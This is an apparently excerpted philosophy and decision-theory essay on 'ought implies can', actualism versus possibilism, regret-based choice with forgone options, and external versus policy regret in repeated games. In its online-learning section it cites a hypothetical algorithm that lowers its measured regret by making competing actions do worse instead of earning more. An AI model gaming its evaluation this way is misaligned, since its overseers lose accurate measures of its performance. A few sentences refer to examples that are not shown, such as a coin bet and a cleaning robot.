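In the main experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he sets off on time but his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated the statement that, at 11:45, Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, while 60% agreed when Adams had chosen to stay at home. In a follow-up, participants' judgements about "ought" correlated with their judgements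 about blame, but not significantly with their judgements about ability.

One participant explained that "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". This looks very much like a speaker cancelling a conversational implication, so it supports Sinnott-Armstrong against *‘Ought Implies Can’*.

Vranas would also predict the link with blame if people often say "ought" to express blame. An experiment by Buckwalter and Turri, which Henne and colleagues cite, is harder for him to explain. Asked about a man who had promised to collect a friend from the airport, 80% of participants chose the statement that he was "obligated" to do so but physically unable to. "Obligated" is harder than "ought" to interpret as a remark about what would have been fitting.

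### If the duty lapses

Vranas accepts that Adams's duty to meet Brown ends before six, but denies that this excuses him. From noon, Adams also had a duty not to do anything that would make him miss the meeting. He broke that duty by going to the cinema, when he could still have kept it.

Frank Jackson objected that this kind of explanation has the order backwards, because making oneself unable to do something is wrong only if failing to do it is wrong. In reply, Vranas describes a man who boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before he is due to marry a woman in Boston. If she calls off the wedding just after he boards, nobody can blame him for not turning up, but he is still to blame for boarding.

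People might blame the man more if the woman didn't cancel the wedding and he left her standing there. Opponents of the principle say this is because he also broke a duty to turn up. Vranas attributes the difference to moral luck, since boarding the plane usually has worse results if she is waiting for him. To separate the two explanations, he imagines two cases in which the results are reversed. In one, the woman arrives intending to kill herself if the man appears, so his absence saves her life. In the other, she cancels the wedding and then kills herself because he boarded the plane. If luck affects blame at all, he is more to blame in the case where she cancelled, although he no longer had any duty to turn up. Someone who rejects moral luck can say that he is equally to blame in both. Neither view requires him to still have a duty to turn up once he is unable to do so.

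Vranas also points out that everyone has to accept that some acts get rid of a duty. For example, a student who owes her professor an essay could end that duty by murdering the professor. What matters is whether she escapes "without residue". A student who went to the cinema instead of writing the essay is still blameworthy and deserves to fail the course, and a debtor who has squandered her money must still repay her debt as soon as she can.

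Adams can't escape the duty to stay able by the same trick. Suppose he gets into a friend's car at four o'clock, knowing that the friend will drive to the cinema and refuse to turn back. From then on he can't avoid missing the meeting, but he could have avoided getting into the car. As long as he was able to keep his promise when he made it, some later choice of his must have removed the ability, and Vranas can blame him for that choice. (This is close to judging each step by the options the agent had just before it.)

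But the duty to stay able only begins when there is something to stay able for. Suppose a man who lives by a lake sells his boat so that nobody can expect him to rescue swimmers. A month later a swimmer gets into trouble and he can't help. He has no duty to rescue her now, and he had none when he sold the boat, because nobody was in danger. Nor has he violated a standing duty to rescue people "if you can", and Vranas thinks moral rules may contain an unspoken clause of this kind. To criticise the man, we would need a separate duty to be prepared for emergencies, which the principle allows for but doesn't provide.

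### When a duty holds and when it falls due

Vranas's account depends on distinguishing the time when a duty holds from the time when it must be performed. At four o'clock, Adams has a duty to meet Brown at six. The principle requires only that, at four o'clock, he can meet Brown at six. If he has become unable to do so by five, the principle still holds, but he no longer has the duty. It remains true afterwards that he ought to have met Brown, because he had a duty to at some time before six.

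Vranas distinguishes his principle from a weaker one, which holds that "ought" implies "can or could have". Adams could have met Brown, so under the weaker principle his duty may last until six. But the same may be true of someone whose car breaks down through no fault of his own, since he also could have met Brown. The weaker principle prevents people from shrinking their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them, but it no longer guarantees that bad luck excuses them.

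On a standard theory in linguistics, "Adams ought to meet Brown" means that he does so in the best of the possibilities under consideration. Bradley (2024) argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the purpose of the conversation helps determine which possibilities those are. People expressing an ideal may consider possibilities that nobody can bring about. People deliberating or giving advice consider only what the agent can do. People assigning blame also consider what the agent can't do, if the inability is the agent's own fault.

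The accounts give the following answers at 5 p.m., when Adams can no longer arrive by six.

| Account | Adams chose the cinema | Adams's car broke down |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought" implies "can" now (Vranas) | no duty to meet Brown, but he broke a duty to stay able | no duty, and he broke none |
| "Ought" implies "can or could have" | duty may survive | duty may survive |
| Bradley, expressing an ideal | he ought to meet Brown | he ought to meet Brown |
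| Bradley, giving advice | no "ought" | no "ought" |
| Bradley, assigning blame | he ought to meet Brown | no "ought" |

Bradley's rule for blame matches the majority answers in the lunch experiment. Bradley derives it from the principle that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, so it isn't just an exception invented to fit the cases. The rule still depends on first judging that Adams was at fault for going to the cinema, and Vranas's duty to stay able is one way to explain why he was.

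### Professor Procrastinate

Adams really couldn't have reached Brown by six. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss someone who could do what is best but wouldn't. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has plenty of time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and never write the review. Nothing would prevent him from writing it. (Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, with a graduate student's paper in place of the book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).)

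Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining so that somebody less qualified writes it is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Should he accept?

According to possibilism, he should. An agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action that he could follow over his life, and the best course here begins with accepting. According to actualism, he should decline, because an agent ought to choose the act that would lead to the best result given what he would in fact do next. If $V(a,b)$ is the value of doing $a$ now and $b$ later, and $\beta(a)$ is what the agent would in fact go on to do after $a$, the two views score an act $a$ as

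$$\text{possibilism: } \max_b V(a,b) \qquad\qquad \text{actualism: } V(a,\beta(a)).$$

Possibilism gives accepting a score of 10 and actualism gives it 0. Both give declining a score of 5.

### Whether a failing removes an option

Possibilists and actualists can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they disagree about which of his abilities matter morally. In one sense, he can write the review because he can accept, and once he has accepted he will be able to write. In a stricter sense, which Smith later preferred, he can write it only if wanting to now would lead him to write it later. He lacks this ability if no intention he could form now would last until the work was due.

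Smith and Jordan Howard Sobel developed the first versions of actualism, in which an agent's failings in effect reduce the agent's options. Sobel considers only courses of action that are "securable", meaning that the agent can do something now that would lead to following them. For Procrastinate, "accept and write" isn't securable, so he ought to decline.

Jackson and Pargetter still count "accept and write" among Procrastinate's options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a short commentary on their paper, quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting the right set of them. Procrastinate should decline if the question is whether to accept or decline, but he should accept and write if the question is which whole course to follow.

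He can't do both. But Jackson and Pargetter hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought, and they argue that theirs doesn't. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument, which is that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that would no longer be true, so he would have had no obligation to decline. He can therefore meet all his obligations by accepting and writing the review.

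This solution has two problems. Jackson and Pargetter have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, since they say Procrastinate ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. Their verdicts also depend on how we divide up the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in descending order of value. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. When the options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", he therefore ought to gamble, even though going to work would be better. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he ought to go to work when we list all three options, but it is then unclear which list he should use.

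### Letting people off for their vices

Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily. A new character, Professor Diligent, differs from Procrastinate in that she would write the review if she accepted. Both decline, and the same less qualified person reviews the book. Under Smith's and Sobel's versions of actualism, Diligent has done wrong because the best result she could have secured was worth 10, while Procrastinate has done exactly what he ought because the best he could have secured was worth 5. His record is better than hers only because of his vice, since their actions and results are identical.

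A more disturbing case involves a murderer who would kill ten people tomorrow if he killed nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he killed one person today. He could easily refrain from killing on both days. Under actualism, he ought to kill someone today. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he thereby violates his obligation to kill nobody over the two days, just as Procrastinate violates his obligation to accept and write. They treat the obligation covering the whole course of action as overriding, in the sense that an agent who meets it has no unfulfilled obligations. Their version therefore excuses vicious agents less than Smith's or Sobel's does, although it still implies that the murderer ought to kill someone when his only choice is what to do today.

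Actualists reply that ignoring an agent's failings can be worse. In Smith's version of the example, a student needs comments on a paper to get a job. If Procrastinate agreed to help and then didn't, the student would get no job. Possibilism would still require him to agree, however terrible the consequences of his failing to help. Christopher Woodard makes a similar point about prudence. Someone too afraid of flying to ever board the plane seems foolish to buy a ticket, even if taking the flight would be best for her.

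Possibilists answer by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and do the work, but given that he won't do it, he ought to decline. This gives him a sensible second-best option, though he still counts as having failed. A friend who knows his habits should presumably advise him to decline. Fred Feldman argues that what we should advise someone to do can differ from what they ought to do, so this advice wouldn't show that declining is right. If an ornery child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

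Two other approaches try to accommodate both sides. Securitists hold that an agent's future failings count only if the agent can't control them now. If a firm resolution today would get the review written, Procrastinate has to make that resolution and accept. *Probabilism*, a proposal from 2023, is designed for an open future, where there may be no settled fact about what someone would freely do. A simple way to apply probabilities to the book review is to let $q$ be the chance that Procrastinate would write it. Accepting is then worth $10q$ on average, so he should accept if $q$ is more than one half. This doesn't require certainty about his failings, but he still escapes the obligation to accept if his habits are bad enough.

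Deliberately acquiring a vice is harder for an actualist to excuse. Suppose Diligent would accept next month's invitation and write the review, but is considering letting her habits slide so that she can decline with a clear conscience. If keeping her habits would lead to a result worth 10 and losing them to one worth 5, she ought to keep them, according to actualism, other things being equal. Like Adams, she would do wrong when she gave up her ability. This criticism does not apply to Procrastinate, whose habits are already bad, unless he too could have prevented them.

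Possibilism can be lenient about such habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who could spend tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Either way, he could give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he would do so only if he read Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, even though playing would make him more selfish, because playing and then donating is as good as reading and then donating. On this view, he does wrong only when he keeps the money tomorrow. Actualism requires him to read Singer tonight because that would lead him to donate.

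Any view that excuses Procrastinate because of what he would do also makes the excuse hard to check. He may tell the editor that he would only let her down, but if he declines, she will never find out whether he would have written the review.

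## Minimising regret when the menu can change

So far, other people have usually judged the agent against its options. Decision theorists also study agents who make this comparison themselves and use it to decide what to do.

Suppose a street trader has to choose her stock for tomorrow. Ice cream (act $a$) will earn 8 if the day is dry and 2 if it is wet. Hot drinks (act $b$) will earn 3 if it is dry and 6 if it is wet. She has no idea how likely rain is, so she can't work out which would earn more on average. She can still use minimax regret, a rule that Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit to Niehans and Savage. For a menu $M$ of options, the regret of option $f$ in state $s$ is

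$$\mathrm{reg}_M(f,s) = \max_{g \in M} u(g,s) - u(f,s),$$

where $u(f,s)$ is what $f$ pays in $s$. This is regret in hindsight. The agent works out the largest regret that each option could bring, and takes the option for which it is smallest.

Hot drinks would earn 5 less than ice cream on a dry day, and ice cream would earn 4 less than hot drinks on a wet day. The maximum regrets are therefore 4 for ice cream and 5 for hot drinks, so the trader chooses ice cream. Then a wholesaler offers her umbrellas (act $c$), which would earn nothing on a dry day and 11 on a wet day.

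| Stock | Dry | Wet | Maximum regret without umbrellas | Maximum regret with umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream ($a$) | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Hot drinks ($b$) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Umbrellas ($c$) | 0 | 11 | – | 8 |

The umbrellas raise the best possible result on a wet day from 6 to 11, so ice cream could now leave her 9 short of that. Hot drinks would leave her 5 short whatever the weather, so she chooses them. The offer of umbrellas has made her switch from ice cream to hot drinks, even though she turns the umbrellas down.

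### Whether an untaken option is relevant

The trader's switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an agent who chooses an option from a large menu should also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it.

Chernoff objected in 1954 that this kind of dependence on the menu makes agents inconsistent. The objection, as Hayashi (2008) explains in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, is that their final choice depends on the order in which they eliminate options. If the trader compares all three options at once, she chooses hot drinks. If she compares them in pairs, ice cream beats hot drinks, and umbrellas beat both. So she ends up with ice cream if she first crosses out umbrellas, but with umbrellas if she first crosses out ice cream, which has the highest maximum regret.

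The usual defence is that the options we pass up are relevant. Hayashi explains that, on this view, a choice is wrong in a given state if another option on the menu would have done better. An option that wasn't on the menu can't make a choice wrong. For example, selling ice cream in the rain is a bigger mistake for someone who could have sold umbrellas than for someone who couldn't.

Hayashi adds that rules which ignore the size of such mistakes can lead to poor choices. Suppose an investor can put any fraction of her savings into a venture. If she invests everything, she will either gain 100 or lose 1. Under the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case, she invests nothing, even though she might miss a gain of 100. Under minimax regret, she invests about 99%, which keeps her regret just below 1 in either case. If the limit on her investment doubled, she would invest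 about twice as much. Under other cautious rules, she may invest some intermediate amount and not increase it when the limit doubles, although she would then miss a much larger gain.

This defence is strongest when the shortfall itself matters to the trader, perhaps because a business partner will compare her earnings with the best she could have made. If she cares only about her earnings, it is harder to see why the umbrellas should matter. She learns nothing about the weather from the offer, and it doesn't change what ice cream or hot drinks will earn.

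The reversal also depends on her uncertainty about the weather. If she thinks rain has a 50% chance, the average earnings are 5.5 for umbrellas, 5 for ice cream and 4.5 for hot drinks, and the expected regrets are 4, 4.5 and 5. Both measures rank the options the same way because the average best result in hindsight, 9.5, doesn't depend on which option she picks. As Halpern and Leung note, minimising expected regret always ranks options the same way as maximising expected payoff.

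They also describe a rule for agents who consider several probabilities possible. The agent finds each option's highest expected regret across those probabilities, then chooses the option for which it is lowest. Suppose the trader knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. Without umbrellas, the highest expected regrets are 2.8 for ice cream and 3.5 for hot drinks, so she chooses ice cream. With umbrellas, they are 6.3 for ice cream, 5 for hot drinks and 5.6 for umbrellas, so she switches to hot drinks as before. If she narrows the range to 40% to 60%, she chooses umbrellas and the reversal disappears.

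### Options that are no longer available

The order of elimination matters more when the agent chooses in stages. Suppose the trader must answer the wholesaler tonight, but can wait until morning to choose between ice cream and hot drinks. She will learn nothing about the weather in the meantime. Tonight she plans to sell hot drinks, so she turns down the umbrellas.

In the morning, she has to decide whether to keep the umbrellas in the comparison. If she drops them, the maximum regrets return to 4 for ice cream and 5 for hot drinks, so she abandons her plan and sells ice cream. If she keeps them, they stay at 9 and 5, so she sells hot drinks as planned.

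In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) call an option like the umbrellas a forgone opportunity, a plan that was available at first but that the agent's own actions have since ruled out. They distinguish the menu of plans still open to the agent from the menu she uses to calculate regret, which may also include forgone opportunities.

The main example is a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam affects her payoff only if it is hard. In that case, she gets a bonus for studying on both days and a penalty for playing on both. Suppose each day of play is worth 5, the bonus is 13 and the penalty is 8.

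| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Maximum regret on day 1 | On day 2, forgone plan dropped | On day 2, forgone plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 13 | 0 | 10 | – | – |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Play on both days | 2 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

On the first day, the student plans to play that day and study the next. Once she has played, she can no longer study on both days. If she still includes studying on both days in the comparison, she studies on the second day as planned. If she drops it, playing again has the lower maximum regret, so she puts off studying again. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination, which is otherwise hard to account for when the student learns nothing new between the two days.

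Halpern and Leung explain the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once we own them, in a similar way. In one study they cite, people given a mug typically demanded twice as much to sell it as they would have paid for it. Halpern and Leung consider a buyer who doesn't know whether an item will be useful. Keeping it is worth 15 if it is useful and 1 if it isn't. Buying and reselling it is worth 1 and 10 in those two cases, and not buying it is worth 0 and 20. At first, the maximum regrets are 19 for keeping it, 14 for reselling it and 15 for not buying it, so the buyer buys it, intending to resell. After the purchase, not buying it is a forgone opportunity. If the buyer drops that option from the comparison, the maximum regrets become 9 for keeping the item and 14 for reselling it, so the buyer keeps it.

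Both examples show that regret could produce familiar behaviour, but not that it does. People might put off studying or hold on to mugs for other reasons.

### When plans stay consistent

Halpern and Leung prove that an agent's preferences never reverse if she keeps the same menu for calculating regret and learns nothing new. The regret of every remaining plan stays the same, so the plan that had the lowest regret at the start still has the lowest.

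Keeping forgone opportunities in the comparison is necessary for consistency in general, but it isn't sufficient, because new information can still change which plan the agent prefers. Suppose two plans both have a regret of 9 in wet weather, but in dry weather the first has a regret of 5 and the second a regret of 3. The plans tie under minimax regret, so the agent may adopt the first. If she then learns that the day will be dry, she will prefer the second.

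Halpern and Leung give an exact condition for agents who consider a set of probabilities. They also allow the agent to give some probabilities more weight than others, but the condition is easier to follow without the weights. Let $E$ be something that the agent may learn, and let $\mathrm{reg}(f \mid E)$ be the highest expected regret of plan $f$ once she has learned it. The condition has two parts. Her regret before the news must satisfy

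$$\mathrm{reg}(f) = \sup_{\Pr}\big[\Pr(E)\,\mathrm{reg}(f \mid E) + \Pr(\neg E)\,\mathrm{reg}(f \mid \neg E)\big],$$

where the supremum is over all the probabilities she considers possible. And if she would have some regret after learning $E$, that regret must add to the total. The wet and dry example fails the second part, because the regret in dry weather makes no difference to a total that the wet weather determines.

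They also offer a simpler condition, based on one called rectangularity. Roughly, the agent's set of probabilities must include every way of combining a probability for the news with probabilities for what will happen after it. But they concede that rectangularity often fails in practice.

Hayashi seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that an agent can be fully consistent over time only if her choices don't depend on the menu at all, which rules out minimax regret and every other menu-dependent rule. But he assumes that agents consider only the options still available, which excludes forgone opportunities.

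Hayashi's example of an investor who must decide when to sell a stock illustrates the difference. Selling immediately gives her a gain of 0. If she waits, the price will either rise by 5 or fall by 7, and then change once more before she has to sell. Under minimax regret, she initially plans to wait, then hold the stock if the price rises and sell if it falls. Suppose it falls. Holding the stock now will leave her with a gain of 4 if the price recovers or a loss of 16 if it falls again.

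| Choice after the first fall | Price recovers | Price falls again | Maximum regret, immediate sale dropped | Maximum regret, immediate sale kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | −16 | 9 | 16 |
| Sell | −7 | −7 | 11 | 11 |

Hayashi's investor drops the immediate sale from the comparison. If the price falls again, the best result left in the comparison is a loss of 7, so holding on seems a smaller mistake and she abandons her plan to sell. (The last column is not part of his example.) If she kept the immediate sale in the comparison, she would sell as planned.

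The two results are therefore compatible. Hayashi acknowledges in a footnote that taking past options into account might restore consistency. The disagreement is about whether a rational agent should do so. Consequentialists consider it irrational to care about options that are gone, because those options can't affect the future. Halpern and Leung reply that people do care about them, for example when they compare a new job with what a different career might have offered, and that caring about them can make behaviour more rational.

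An agent who drops them can still avoid plans she won't carry out. If the trader knows tonight that she would sell ice cream in the morning, she can ignore hot drinks and choose between ice cream and umbrellas. She takes the umbrellas because their maximum regret is 8, compared with 9 for ice cream. Hayashi calls this sophistication, and his agents treat their future choices as if someone else will make them. The trader now keeps to her plans, but she has to settle for umbrellas because she knows she wouldn't sell hot drinks in the morning.

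Keeping forgone opportunities has a drawback too, as Halpern and Leung show with the secretary problem. An employer interviews applicants one at a time, and must hire or reject each before seeing the next. She can rank the applicants she has seen but doesn't know how they compare with those to come. Suppose each step in rank is worth the same. If she ignores the applicants she has rejected, she minimises her maximum regret by hiring the first one who ranks in the top half of those seen so far. If she keeps them in the comparison, she hires the first applicant who isn't the worst so far, because she might already have rejected the best of all. She would then see a fourth applicant only if each of the first three was worse than the one before, which happens one time in six if they arrive in random order. Halpern and Leung suggest a compromise in which the agent gives less weight to opportunities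 she passed up long ago.

In *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Krähmer and Stone (2005) model an agent who imagines how she would have gone on to behave if she had chosen differently. They find that regret can make her either too conservative or eager to make up for missed opportunities.

### Paying for a smaller menu

Turning down the umbrellas reduced the trader's regret, though she didn't do it for that reason. Once she drops them from the comparison, the lowest maximum regret available to her falls from 5 to 4. An agent who foresaw this might get rid of options on purpose.

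Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models agents who do this. They first choose a menu, then choose an option from it, and only later find out which option would have been best. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$V(A) = \max_{p \in A} E\Big[u(p) - K\big(\max_{q \in A} u(q) - u(p)\big)\Big],$$

where $K \geq 0$ is the weight the agent gives to regret and $E$ is the average over the possible states. In Sarver's model these states are the agent's possible future tastes, but the formula works in the same way for the trader's weather.

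The option with the highest average payoff also has the lowest expected regret, so we can write the formula as

$$V(A) = F(A) - K\big(H(A) - F(A)\big),$$

where $F(A)$ is the best average payoff from a single option and $H(A)$ is the average of the best payoffs in hindsight. These are the foresight and hindsight comparators from the coin bet.

Suppose the trader now thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely. Her best average from $\{a,b\}$ is 5, from ice cream. The best results in hindsight are 8 and 6, which average 7, so her expected regret is 2 and the menu is worth $5 - 2K$. Hot drinks alone are worth 4.5, with no regret because she has no alternative. If $K$ is greater than 0.25, she prefers hot drinks alone and would pay up to $2K - 0.5$ to remove ice cream from the menu, even though she would choose it if she had both.

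| Menu | Value | With $K = 0.1$ | With $K = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream only, $\{a\}$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hot drinks only, $\{b\}$ | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Umbrellas only, $\{c\}$ | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Ice cream and hot drinks, $\{a,b\}$ | $5 - 2K$ | 4.8 | 4 |
| All three, $\{a,b,c\}$ | $5.5 - 4K$ | 5.1 | 3.5 |

When $K = 0.5$, the full menu is the worst of the five, although it contains everything that the others do.

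Sarver's main axiom, called dominance, specifies when an extra option can't help. Writing $A \succeq B$ when the agent likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, the axiom is

$$\text{if } \{p\} \succeq \{q\} \text{ and } p \in A, \text{ then } A \succeq A \cup \{q\}.$$

If the agent would be at least as happy to commit to $p$ as to $q$, adding $q$ to a menu that contains $p$ can't improve it, since she has no reason to choose $q$. In standard theory, adding $q$ makes no difference. Sarver's axiom also allows it to make the menu worse, because $q$ may turn out to be better than everything else on the menu, and she would then regret not choosing it. For the trader, adding hot drinks to a menu of ice cream makes the menu worse. Ice cream is better on average, so the axiom doesn't settle whether adding it to a menu of hot drinks is an improvement, which depends on $K$.

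Sarver proves that an agent's preferences between menus fit his formula if and only if they satisfy dominance and versions of three standard axioms. These axioms require that preferences are complete and transitive, that they are continuous, and that mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't change which the agent prefers (independence). An observer can therefore find signs of regret without seeing what the agent chooses from a menu. But the observer can't usually determine $K$, because an agent with strong regret and little uncertainty may have the same preferences as one with weaker regret and more uncertainty.

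Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, find a similar effect in models of people searching through options. Beyond a certain number, extra options make people who experience regret worse off.

### What limits the preference for fewer options

In Sarver's basic model, regret affects only which menus the agent wants, not what she chooses from a given menu. Whatever $K$ is, the trader chooses ice cream from $\{a,b\}$ and umbrellas from the full menu, so she doesn't violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

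It also never makes her prefer a menu to having only the best option on it. If the trader could remove either ice cream or hot drinks, she would remove hot drinks, keep her average of 5 and avoid the regret. She would pay to remove ice cream only if she couldn't remove hot drinks.

A third limit comes from regret about the choice of menu. The basic formula gives the trader no regret if she sells only hot drinks, but on a dry day she might well regret having given up the ice cream. Sarver therefore considers an agent with two kinds of regret. She gives weight $K_0$ to the gap between her result and the best that any menu on offer would have allowed, and weight $K_1$ to the gap between her result and the best on the menu she chose. She then chooses between menus as if she had a single regret weight of

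$$K = \frac{K_1}{1 + K_0}.$$

If $K_1 = 0.5$ and $K_0 = 0$, the trader would pay to lose the ice cream. If $K_0$ rises to 1, her effective weight falls to 0.25 and she no longer gains by losing it. Losing it reduces her regret less than before, because she will still compare her result with what ice cream would have earned. If $K_1$ is zero, leaving only regret about the menu, she has no reason to prefer fewer options. Keeping forgone opportunities in the comparison therefore weakens the incentive to discard options, and it also helps agents keep to their plans.

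### Regret or temptation

People may also want fewer options because they are afraid of temptation. A dieter might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, which Sarver compares with his own, includes an axiom called set betweenness:

$$\text{if } A \succeq B, \text{ then } A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B.$$

Combining two menus produces one that is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. A dieter may prefer a menu with only salad to one with salad and cake, since resisting the cake takes effort. But the menu with both can't be worse than cake alone, because the dieter could give in and eat the cake without effort.

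Regret can make a menu worse than any of its options alone. If $K$ is greater than 0.25, the trader values $\{a,b\}$ below both ice cream alone and hot drinks alone, which violates set betweenness. If $K$ is below 0.25, the value of $\{a,b\}$ lies between the values of the other two menus, and temptation could explain her preferences among the three as well as regret does.

Even a violation doesn't prove that regret is responsible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini have a more general model in which an agent may face several temptations at once, so giving in to one still means resisting the others. A menu can then be worse than any one of its options alone. Sarver proves that this model fits exactly the same preferences between menus as a version of his own in which the weight on regret varies from state to state. The agent's later choices don't help either, because the matching models predict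 the same choices from every menu. An observer would need some other kind of evidence to tell whether the agent is avoiding regret or temptation.

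## Learning agents whose past choices lower the standard

Researchers often judge a learning agent by the best result available in a world that its earlier actions have already changed. Two such standards are external regret in repeated games and asymptotic optimality in reinforcement learning.

In online learning, a player acts in many rounds and learns from the payoffs as it goes, so theorists usually ask it to do nearly as well as if it had repeated the single best action throughout. They don't expect it to find the best possible sequence of actions.

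External regret measures how far the player falls short of that. Let $u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ after the actions $x_1,\dots,x_t$. The earlier actions matter because the opponent may react to them. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{external regret} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y) - u_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)\big].$$

(If the player chooses at random, we take the average.) A good algorithm keeps total regret sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. But the formula replaces only the current action with $y$. It leaves the player's earlier actions and the opponent's responses to them unchanged.

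### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent plays repeatedly against an opponent that uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. If the opponent's moves are held fixed, always cooperating would have earned 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so defecting was the best single action and the player's external regret is zero. But if the player had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300, which is 196 more.

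| Player | Earns | Best single action, opponent's moves fixed | External regret | Best single action, opponent free to react | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 (defect) | 0 | 300 (cooperate) | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 (defect) | 200 | 300 (cooperate) | 0 |

The most a player can earn against tit-for-tat is 302, not 500, by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) observes that external regret assumes a peculiar situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's original moves while the player secretly makes others. Good-enough synthesis similarly held the doors fixed, so it did not count the noisy cleaning robot's behavior as a failure.

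A player can therefore reduce its external regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives earn less. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that discovers an action that always leads the opponent to make every action in the next round as bad as possible. If the algorithm keeps playing that action, its regret stops growing even though it earns almost nothing, and they comment that it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

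In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can lower the standard it is judged by without trying to. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so each time the player cooperates, it falls at least 1 further behind the strategy of always defecting. To keep its external regret low against tit-for-tat, the player has to defect in nearly every round, and it then earns only about 1 per round.

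### Letting the opponent react

Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the player with what it would have earned if it had repeated the same action from the start and the opponent had reacted accordingly:

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(y,\dots,y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Policy regret equals external regret if the opponent ignores past moves. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, as they do for the constant defector, whose policy regret is 196. For a given opponent, the comparator no longer depends on what the player does, so the player can reduce its policy regret only by earning more.

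*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent reacts to the player, and considers whether low policy regret at least implies low external regret. Tit-for-tat shows that it doesn't. In a long game against tit-for-tat, a player with low policy regret must earn about 3 per round, which requires cooperating nearly all the time. (Alternating between the two moves earns an average of 2.5.) The player's external regret is then about 2 per round.

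### Why the opponent's memory matters

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Any algorithm plays some action $y$ first with probability $p > 0$. Suppose the opponent gives a reward of 0 in every later round if the player's first action was $y$, and 1 otherwise. The player's policy regret is then about $pT$, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. A player that picks between two actions by tossing a coin loses, on average, about half the reward it could have earned. But its external regret is zero, because after the first round every action gives the same reward.

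A player can achieve low policy regret if the opponent eventually forgets the player's past actions. An opponent has memory $m$ if the payoff depends only on the player's current action and previous $m$ actions, so tit-for-tat has a memory of 1. Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, then give the average payoff to an ordinary learning algorithm as if it came from a single round. If the batch is longer than the opponent's memory, only the first $m$ rounds of the batch depend on earlier batches.

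Suppose the player uses batches of 10 rounds against tit-for-tat. If it cooperated in the previous batch, cooperating again earns 30 and defecting earns 14. If it defected in the previous batch, cooperating earns 27 and defecting earns 10. An algorithm that would learn to defect if it chose round by round now learns to cooperate.

If the ordinary algorithm has an external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched version has a policy regret of at most

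$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The middle term covers the first $m$ rounds of each batch, and the last term covers an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the middle term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a standard algorithm whose external regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the best batch length grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the policy regret over a million rounds is 10,000, compared with an external regret of 1,000. In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a better method could avoid this increase. They also extended the method to comparators that may switch actions a fixed number of times, which would include one that cooperates until the last round and then defects.

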